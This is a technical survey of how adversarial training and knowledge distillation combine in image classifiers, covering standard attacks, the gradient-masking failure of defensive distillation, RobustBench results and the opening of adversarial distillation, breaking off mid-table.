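# Combining adversarial training with knowledge distillation in image classifiers: when the two stack and when they interfere

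## Background on attacks, adversarial training and distillation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has just altered to fool it. In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and Chung (2025) point out in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training works best on large networks. Small devices need small networks, so researchers usually combine the two methods to pass the robustness of a large teacher down to a compact student. Whether this works better than adversarially training the small network directly depends on the teacher and on how performance is measured.

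### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put this formally. Let $g$ be a classifier with one score $g_k$ per class, and let $x$ be an image that $g$ correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

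$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon,$$

where $d$ is a distance, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $z$ is still a valid image. The set of changes the attacker may make, together with what the attacker knows about the network, is the threat model.

The distance stands in for human judgement. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial example by two classifiers, one of them a person: the network changes its answer and the person does not. Nobody can run a person inside a training loop, so the field uses $L_p$ norms of the difference $v = z - x$:

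$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly.

The norms permit quite different attacks. Most results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The standard L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031 per value. Changing every value by that amount produces a change with an L1 size of about 96 and an L2 length of about 1.74, well above the customary L2 limit of 0.5. But the L2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the L-infinity limit permits,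 so each limit allows some attacks that the other forbids.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter, starting with a linear unit with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the unit's activation rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

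### Four attacks, roughly from weak to strict

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

with $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the true label.

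Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it projects the result back into the permitted set, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, and the number in a name like PGD-20 is the number of steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The training method they built on this conjecture has held up better than the conjecture itself.

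Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks (C&W) to find the smallest change that succeeds. For the present purpose the part that matters is the quantity the attack optimises, which uses the logits $z_i$, the raw class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$-z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

This is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Ordinary PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero when the network is extremely confident, so PGD can stall on an image that is easy to attack. This is one form of gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a network look robust. In L-infinity comparisons, "C&W" often means PGD run on this logit loss, and Mądry and colleagues used it that way.

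Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, starting at $2\epsilon$ and halving it whenever progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients and targets nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients. Croce and Hein designed the set so that evaluators would have nothing to tune. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

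Measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can only lower it. On one CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7, 45.8% under PGD-20 and 46.8% under C&W with 30 steps, so C&W is not reliably stronger than PGD-20. The choice of loss can matter more than the optimiser. Across the 43 L-infinity models in Croce and Hein's comparison, average robust accuracy under the best standard PGD variant was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with their logit ratio, a difference as large as the entire improvement reported for many methods. Their self-adjusting step size lowered accuracy by only another one to two points.

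All these figures except Square Attack's share assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker lacks these and either queries the network and observes its outputs, or builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. Using a substitute is much weaker against adversarially trained networks. PGD-7 examples made on an independently trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' network reduced the original's accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 64.2%, and examples from a copy trained only on clean images reduced it to 86.0%. White-box testing is therefore the norm.

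### The two baselines: PGD-AT and TRADES

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on FGSM examples, averaging the loss on clean images with the loss on altered ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that with larger budgets a network can overfit to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and show no robustness to PGD whatever. Their remedy, now called PGD-AT, is to write the goal as a worst case and attack with PGD during training:

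$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the network's output probabilities, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that attack produces. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images (seven PGD steps in the original CIFAR-10 work), updates the weights on the altered images, and then discards those images because the updated network will have different weaknesses.

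This objective includes no clean images, which lowers clean accuracy. The method also needs a network with enough capacity. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks that could learn the clean task predict the same class for every image after PGD training. That finding is much of the case for training small networks with a teacher.

TRADES, the other standard baseline, splits the objective in two:

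$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image. The second penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the clean and altered images, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. The second term doesn't use the true label, so a network could minimize it while being confidently wrong on both images; the first term prevents this. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. TRADES already uses a kind of soft target, because it trains the network's prediction on the altered image to match its own probabilities for the clean one. A distillation method that uses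 TRADES as its baseline therefore replaces one source of soft targets with another.

### Distillation and temperature

Ordinary labels are hard: all the probability sits on one class. A teacher's output is a soft label, which also records how plausible the teacher finds the other classes. A well-trained teacher is often so sure that this extra information all but vanishes, so distillation divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

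$$p_i^{T} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Take invented logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At $T=4$ they are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, and the teacher's view that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck is now plain to the student. In its usual form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p_{\mathrm{student}}^{1}\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{teacher}}^{T}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{student}}^{T}\big).$$

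The first part is normal training on true labels at temperature 1. The second pulls the student's softened probabilities towards the teacher's. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of that second part by roughly $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ restores them, so that the mixing weight $\alpha$ keeps about the same meaning at any temperature. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the step size in PGD.)

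This loss does not include $\delta$. Plain distillation matches the student to the teacher only on clean images, so it does not penalize the student for changing its prediction when the image is perturbed.

### RobustBench as a scale

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores submitted networks with AutoAttack and replaces an entry's score when someone finds a stronger attack on it. The figures below, from its CIFAR-10 track at L-infinity 8/255 as listed in April 2026, give a sense of what counts as a high score. WideResNets are large networks whose names include their depth and width, and ResNet-18 is a small network often used as the student in distillation work.

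| Entry | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Low Temperature Distillation | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.21% | 56.94% |
| Best ResNet-18 without added images | ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| Top entry, 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

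In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 robust models on this track average 53.44% robust and 87.49% clean accuracy. The 20 models on the L2 track, which has a limit of 0.5, average 76.36% robust accuracy, so figures from the two tracks are not comparable. Model size and training data account for much of the variation between models. A slightly modified ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50% robust accuracy, six points above the best ResNet-18 trained without synthetic images. A two-point gain can therefore be attributed to distillation only if the models being compared have the same architecture and training data.

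### What it means for two techniques to stack

The clean way to ask whether two techniques help each other is a two-by-two design: train four networks, with neither technique, with each alone and with both, and run one fixed attack on all of them. The combination stacks if it scores above the better single technique and interferes if it scores below it. Whether the gains add up is a further question, and the interaction term answers it:

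$$I = R_{\mathrm{both}} - R_{\mathrm{AT}} - R_{\mathrm{KD}} + R_{\mathrm{neither}},$$

where $R$ is robust accuracy, AT stands for adversarial training and KD for distillation. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome (invented) | Neither | KD alone | AT alone | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10% | 18% | 45% | 53% | 0 |
| Sub-additive | 10% | 18% | 45% | 49% | −4 |
| Interfering | 10% | 18% | 45% | 41% | −12 |

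Distillation alone adds 8 points here and adversarial training alone adds 35, so the combination would reach 53% if the gains added fully. The sub-additive combination reaches 49%, which still counts as stacking because it exceeds the 45% from adversarial training alone. Only in the last row would dropping distillation give a better result.

Real tables rarely look like this, because under a strict attack the scores for standard training and distillation alone both tend to be zero. Standard training scores 0.0% on RobustBench, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried against networks trained with defensive distillation, an early defence that used soft labels and no adversarial examples. A robust teacher could raise the distillation-only score. When both scores are zero, the interaction term equals the difference between the combination and adversarial training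 alone, and most of the evidence amounts to that difference.

The verdict can flip with the attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under FGSM adversarial training alone scores 56% and the combination 61%, while under AutoAttack the same two networks score 48% and 46%. The techniques stack by one measure and interfere by the other, and the stricter attack is the one to believe, since it found adversarial examples that were there all along. Something close to this has happened on RobustBench with an add-on that is not distillation. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced an operator that filters small variations out of an already trained network's features, and its abstract claimed a rise from 71.07% to a record 72.08%. RobustBench now lists 68.94% for that network, after an attack that substitutes a smooth approximation for the operator when it computes gradients. A gain of one point became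 a loss of two. The same operator on the current top network went from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack and then to 73.10%. (Bunzel, who goes by the AutoAttack column, still names the 75.28% model as the most robust.)

The choice of baseline matters just as much. A hypothetical combination that scores 50% on a WideResNet-34-10 would be six points above the PGD-AT entry but three below the TRADES entry. Part of the nine-point gap between those entries comes from differences in training recipe rather than the loss function. The checkpoint used for the baseline deserves particular scrutiny, because adversarially trained networks often lose robust test accuracy late in training (robust overfitting), and a baseline taken from the last epoch makes almost any competing method look good. Lee and Chung call a teacher effective only if its students beat TRADES on average, which is a fairer test than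 beating PGD-AT.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

The literature uses "transfer" for three things. Attack transfer means that an adversarial example made on one network also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this between an ordinary and an adversarially trained MNIST network. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made on the ordinary one, and the ordinary network had an error rate of 40.9% on examples made on the adversarially trained one. Robustness transfer, the goal of adversarial distillation, means that a student acquires its teacher's resistance to attack. Researchers also hope for cross-norm transfer, in which a network trained against one kind of change, such as L-infinity, also withstands others, such as L2 or L1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues caution that defences often work only against particular types of attack.

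Attack transfer and robustness transfer can occur separately, but they can also be related. Lee and Chung measure attack transfer as the share of adversarial examples made on the student that also fool the teacher, and use it to predict how well robustness will transfer. In their experiments, a high share indicates better robustness transfer to the student, although attack transfer is ordinarily a weakness that attackers exploit.

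## Defensive distillation, alone and on top of adversarial training

Distillation entered this field as a standalone defence, with no robust teacher and no adversarial examples. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained a network, relabelled the training images with its soft labels, and trained a second network of the same design on the new labels. This method, which they called defensive distillation, cut the success rate of the attack they tried almost to zero, but a small change to that attack defeated it the same year. It is no longer a credible defence on its own. Researchers have also added it to adversarial training, but the choice of attack used to measure the reported gain casts doubt on whether the two methods stack.

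### The procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps.

1. Train a network on the usual hard labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature $T$ before the softmax.
2. Run this teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its output probabilities.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on the same images, again at temperature $T$, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
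4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

The student is as large as its teacher, so the method does not compress the network. Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to help because hard labels push a network towards overconfidence, even on a badly written 7 that resembles a 1. They acknowledged that a perfectly trained student would reproduce its teacher's outputs and so be no more robust than the teacher. They attributed the difference they observed to imperfect optimization and a finite training set.

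They also expected the temperature itself to make the network less sensitive to its input. Write $p_i^T$ for the probability of class $i$ at temperature $T$, $z_i$ for the logits and $x_j$ for a single pixel value. Then

$$\frac{\partial p_i^T}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,p_i^T\sum_l p_l^T\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

If the logits stay fixed, a high temperature shrinks these derivatives through the factor $1/T$. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the trained weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, and left the formal analysis to future work.

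However, training at $T=100$ fits $z/100$ to the labels, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. Their derivatives grow by the same factor, which cancels the $1/T$. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T=100$.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Take a network with two classes, trained at $T=100$, and an image for which the scaled logits $z/100$ differ by 5 in favour of the correct class. Let $m$ be the gap that enters the softmax. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

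$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x m.$$

During training, $m=5$ and the fraction is about 0.0067, which is small but usable. At deployment the temperature is 1, so the full logit gap of 500 enters the softmax.

| | Training, $T=100$ | Deployment, $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gap entering the softmax | 5 | 500 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.993 | 1 after rounding |
| Factor in the gradient | 0.0067 | $7\times10^{-218}$, stored as 0 |
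| Predicted class | correct | correct |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the gradient rounds to zero. FGSM uses the gradient's sign, so it returns the image unchanged. PGD also fails unless its random starting point lands where the network is less certain. Any gap above roughly 104 makes the gradient zero. At $T=100$ a scaled gap of just over 1 is enough, while at $T=20$ it takes about 5, so a higher temperature blocks the gradient on more images.

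The predicted class is the same in both columns because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. This is true for every image, clean or altered, so the student has exactly the same adversarial examples at $T=100$ and $T=1$. An attack that succeeds at one temperature and fails at the other has missed examples that exist. Returning the temperature to 1 therefore cannot add robustness, and any real benefit of defensive distillation has to come from the soft labels.

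A high temperature does not cause the problem in ordinary distillation. There the teacher trains at temperature 1 and has logits of ordinary size, and a student that matches it at $T=4$ learns logits of the same size. In defensive distillation the teacher itself trains at $T$, and the student inherits its inflated logits. (Low Temperature Distillation, which appears on RobustBench, is a later and different method that includes adversarial training.)

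### The original evidence

Papernot and colleagues tested their defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The attack ranks pixels by how much changing them would push the network towards a chosen wrong class, changes the highest-ranked ones by a large amount, and repeats. They let it change at most 112 input values and counted a success only when the network output the chosen class. They made 900 attempts per network, using 100 images with nine wrong classes for each.

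At $T=100$, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. At $T=20$, clean accuracy fell slightly on MNIST, from 99.51% to 99.05%, and rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 80.95% to 81.39%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, so a defence that hardly changed it was very attractive.

They took the smaller gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother. At $T=100$, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. But they ran their calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers below about $1.2\times10^{-38}$ start to lose precision. Most of the gradients they measured were below that threshold, which in hindsight is the clearest sign in their results that the effect was numerical.

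In one control experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on generic softened labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and a small constant for the others. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% with distillation. They concluded that the information about similar classes in the teacher's probabilities made the difference. The size of the logits explains the result at least as well. A network needs only a modest logit gap to reach a target of 0.9, so generic softening keeps the logits small, while training at a high temperature makes them large.

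They also argued that the defence "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers", because they thought existing attacks were already close to optimal against any network and found it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the distillation. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then extended the claim to FGSM. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of test images against the undefended network and on fewer than 1.5% against the network distilled at $T=100$. An attack that returns most images unchanged would also be expected to have such a low success rate.

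### The break

JSMA needed little modification to break defensive distillation. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) first explains why the original attack failed. The version that Papernot and colleagues ran differentiates the softmax output, where the gradient is zero. A second version differentiates the logits, where the gradient is nonzero, but it treats a change in any logit as equally important. It can reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises another class's logit by 15, even when that other class would still have a probability of practically zero. Distillation makes this mistake far more common because it inflates the logits.

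Carlini and Wagner went back to differentiating the softmax output but divided the logits by $T$ first, which restores the gradient. They also simplified the rule for ranking pixels to let the attack consider them one at a time instead of in pairs. On an MNIST network distilled at $T=100$, the modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but an effective defence should still have made the attack harder than it was against the ordinary network.

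In their longer paper on evaluating robustness, Carlini and Wagner ran their logit-based attacks on distilled and undistilled networks. The attacks always succeeded on both, so the useful comparison is how large a change they needed. The figures here are averages over randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. L0 is the number of pixels changed.

| Size of the change needed | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
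|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L-infinity distances to the nearest adversarial examples rose by about 80%. But the L-infinity distance of 0.023 is still within the 0.031 limit that later became standard, and the temperature does not seem to be responsible for the gain. When they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature had no measurable effect on the L2 distance (the correlation was −0.05), although the success rate of the older JSMA attack fell from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$.

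Their other attack doesn't use the distilled network's gradients, so it works even against a defence that blocks gradients completely. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network, continuing past the decision boundary until the wrong class led by a margin $\kappa$ in the logits, and then tested the resulting examples on the distilled network. With a margin of 40, every example transferred. Between two ordinary networks, a margin of 20 was enough for nearly all of them to transfer, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

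Dividing the logits by $T$ made several attacks effective again, but distillation still resisted FGSM. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. FGSM is a poor test of defensive distillation even after this correction, because a network can resist it and still have an adversarial example close to every image.

### The 2017 revision

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted the criticism. They acknowledged that attackers could get around their defence with examples that transfer from an undefended substitute network, or with optimization attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. They explained that the optimization attacks worked because distillation had only masked the gradients.

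The revised method keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and gets its soft labels from a different source. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Papernot and McDaniel left it on after training, ran the teacher 20 times on each training image, and used the variance of the logits, $\sigma(x)$, as a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. The student has one additional class, for outliers, and its labels are

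$$k_{\mathrm{correct}}(x)=1-w\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'}\sigma(x')},\qquad k_{\mathrm{outlier}}(x)=w\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'}\sigma(x')},$$

with every other class at zero and $w=0.9$. The most uncertain training image therefore gets a label of 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for outlier. An extra term in the training loss acts on the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one, to deal with very small changes. The labels no longer record which classes resemble each other, so the original reason for using a teacher's probabilities has gone. The teacher now supplies only a measure of doubt.

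On MNIST, the revised student had a clean accuracy of 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it flagged fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. The defence now counted as successful if the student either classified an image correctly or flagged it. By that measure, it succeeded on a large fraction of FGSM-type and JSMA examples up to an L2 size of about 4, but the optimization attack still got through at a range of settings. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the student with examples made on substitute networks, both defended and undefended. These worked about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the student's protection did not come from masked gradients. If it had, the substitutes' examples should have worked much better than direct attacks.

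This is decent evidence against masking, though it comes from the defence's designers, who applied existing attacks directly and describe their evaluation as preliminary. They also suggested adding adversarial training, which would teach the student to map adversarial examples to the correct class or the outlier class. They expected the two methods to complement each other but did not test the combination.

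### What layering should do

How the original defence combines with adversarial training depends on the temperature at which the training attack runs. If the network trains on adversarial examples at temperature $T$ throughout, the attack works on the scaled logits and so has usable gradients. The result is essentially adversarial training with soft labels. Deploying the network at temperature 1 then multiplies the logits by $T$ without changing any prediction. This leaves the real robustness gained from adversarial training and soft labels unchanged, but raises the robustness measured with FGSM or ordinary PGD.

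If defensive distillation comes first and adversarial training follows at temperature 1, the gradient is zero on images that the distilled network already classifies confidently and correctly, so the training attack returns them unchanged. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training on clean images, at least until the weights have changed a lot. A test with FGSM would not reveal this, because the same zero gradients would also stop the test attack. The combination could therefore score well under FGSM and still be less robust than adversarial training alone. These are predictions from the arithmetic rather than measured results.

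### A two-point gain under FGSM

Mehta and colleagues tested the combination on MNIST with a convolutional network, and their results under FGSM look like a clear case of stacking.

| Network under FGSM | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.97% | 5.810 |
| Adversarial training | 97.18% | 0.167 |
| Adversarial training with defensive distillation | 99.18% | 0.027 |

The two-point gain removes about 70% of the remaining errors. But the comparison lacks a network trained with distillation alone. In Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM test, distillation alone held the attack's success rate below 1.5%, at a perturbation size that made their undefended network fail on 88% of images. Mehta and colleagues' undefended network failed on only 40%, so their attack was probably milder. Distillation alone could easily have scored 98% or more in their comparison.

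The 99.18% accuracy under attack is suspicious because it is about what distilled MNIST networks score on clean images (99.05% in Papernot and colleagues' experiments and 99.1% in Carlini and Wagner's). If the gradients were zero, FGSM would leave most images unchanged, and accuracy would stay near its clean level. Inflated logits would also explain the very low loss, since they make the loss practically zero wherever the network is right. The gain could still be real, as the soft labels may have helped a little and MNIST is easy enough that high scores under a mild attack are plausible anyway. But one cannot tell a real improvement from a masked gradient from FGSM results.

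Mehta and colleagues also implemented DeepFool, PGD and an iterated version of FGSM, but their abstract gives the layered result for FGSM only. In their standard form, the other three attacks would not have settled whether the layered defense is robust. Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool fails on distilled networks because the gradient is almost always zero, and PGD and iterated FGSM normally rely on the same gradient.

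A convincing test would train all four networks and attack each one through its logits. Also trying high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network would catch masking that has some other cause. AutoAttack meets the basic requirement too, because inflated logits do not affect its logit ratio, which is a good reason to give more weight to the later AutoAttack comparisons of distilled students.

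### Bagging as an indirect comparison

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, compared adversarial training with defensive distillation and combined each with bagging, which trains several networks on random resamples of the training data and averages their outputs. They did not train a network with both adversarial training and distillation. They used ten networks and two attacks, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is close to PGD without the random start. The FGSM budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and the BIM budgets were 0.2 and 0.02, so BIM is not the stricter test here. Their adversarial training used FGSM examples.

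| Accuracy | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, BIM | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single undefended network | 37.91% | 9.06% | 17.78% | 11.92% |
| Adversarial training | 35.86% | 54.20% | 17.78% | 31.07% |
| Defensive distillation | 7.98% | 38.29% | 18.28% | 36.35% |
| Bagging | 57.16% | 92.33% | 35.71% | 71.66% |
| Bagging with adversarial training | 87.03% | 98.40% | 50.10% | 70.17% |
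| Bagging with defensive distillation | 9.54% | 45.14% | 18.39% | 45.69% |

Bagging raised FGSM accuracy on MNIST by 51 points for adversarial training but by less than 2 for defensive distillation. Strauss and colleagues say only that the combination with distillation does not show the same tendency, but it scores below bagging alone in all four columns of their results, by 48 points on MNIST under FGSM and by 26 on CIFAR-10 under BIM. Distillation therefore interferes strongly with bagging, whereas adversarial training stacks with it in three columns and falls slightly short of bagging alone in the fourth.

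The experiment by Strauss and colleagues is weak evidence that defensive distillation interferes with other defences in general, partly because they probably didn't use the standard kind of distillation. Their printed formula divides the teacher's output probabilities by the temperature, instead of its logits. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at their temperature of 10 even a completely certain teacher would produce a label of about 0.109 for its chosen class and 0.099 for each of the other nine. Labels that flat give a student almost nothing to learn from and don't push it to develop inflated logits. This would explain why their distilled network did so badly under FGSM, when Papernot and McDaniel's network, at a higher temperature and with the same budget, had looked almost invulnerable. If the formula describes what they ran, the experiment tests the effect of very flat labels and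 provides little evidence about gradient masking by distillation.

The adversarial training baseline is also weak. The adversarially trained network did no better than an undefended one on either dataset under FGSM, the attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, the two reported figures are identical. Goodfellow and colleagues got a large gain from the same kind of training on MNIST, so training in this setup probably went wrong or stopped too early.

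The attacks on the ensembles also look unreliable. Strauss and colleagues attacked an undefended MNIST ensemble with BIM twice, first using the gradient of a single member and then the average gradient of all ten. The ensemble still classified 65.18% of images correctly under the single-member attack and 88.75% under the averaged one, although the averaged attack used more information about the ensemble. They suggest that the members' gradients point in different directions, which blocks the attack. The comparison of combined defences uses only the averaged gradient, so its BIM scores for bagging are probably too high. Neither of their attacks optimizes the logits or was designed around how the defences work.

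### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They distinguish a static adversary, who runs standard attacks without knowing about the defence, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Under this definition, an adversary using standard FGSM or BIM is static. The paper uses an adaptive adversary throughout, with an optimization attack like Carlini and Wagner's and about 100 test images per dataset.

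Warren He and colleagues examined three combinations of defences. The first, feature squeezing, compares a network's outputs on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed with a median filter, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The second is an ensemble of specialist networks. The researchers assembled the third themselves from three adversarial-example detectors that others had designed independently.

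Feature squeezing shows how misleading a static test can be. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against FGSM and JSMA, on a test set in which half the images were adversarial. They had also argued that the two kinds of squeezing complement each other, because reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. He et al. attacked each component separately. On MNIST, cutting the image to two colour levels raised the average L2 change needed from 1.38 to 3.86, so that component made attacks harder. A three-by-three median filter lowered it from 1.38 to 1.29, so it gave no protection. The full detector was not much harder to fool than the colour reduction alone.

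The three combined detectors gave a similar result. An adaptive attacker could evade all three at once with hardly more distortion than the best single detector required. As a partial explanation, He and colleagues point out that adversarial examples built to beat one defence often beat others too, so the defences share weaknesses and combining them adds less protection than one would hope.

None of their combinations included adversarial training or distillation, so applying the result to this pair is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one for the temperature trick, which an attacker can defeat with a single division. If the pattern holds, a network with both defences should be about as robust as one with adversarial training alone, the stronger of the two. Any further improvement would have to come from the soft labels.

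## How adversarial distillation merges the two in one training objective

Adversarial distillation attacks the student at every training step, as adversarial training does, and takes soft labels for the attacked images from a teacher that is already robust. Defensive distillation also used soft labels, but it trained without attacks. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) introduced the basic method, ARD, and most later methods change only where the teacher appears in the formula. The attack on the student provides most of the robustness, and a suitable teacher adds a few points.

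### The shared frame

Write $s(x)$ for the student's output probabilities on an image $x$ and $t(x)$ for the teacher's. A subscript $y$ picks out the probability of the true class, and a superscript $T$ marks probabilities softened at temperature $T$. The teacher's weights stay fixed. Every method then has the form

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\mathrm{outer}}(x,\delta^*)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\mathrm{inner}}(x,\delta).$$

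The inner step perturbs the image, and the outer step trains the student to match the teacher on the perturbed image. PGD-AT is the special case in which there is no teacher and both steps use cross-entropy with the true label as the loss.

| Method | Inner step maximizes | Outer step minimizes |
|---|---|---|
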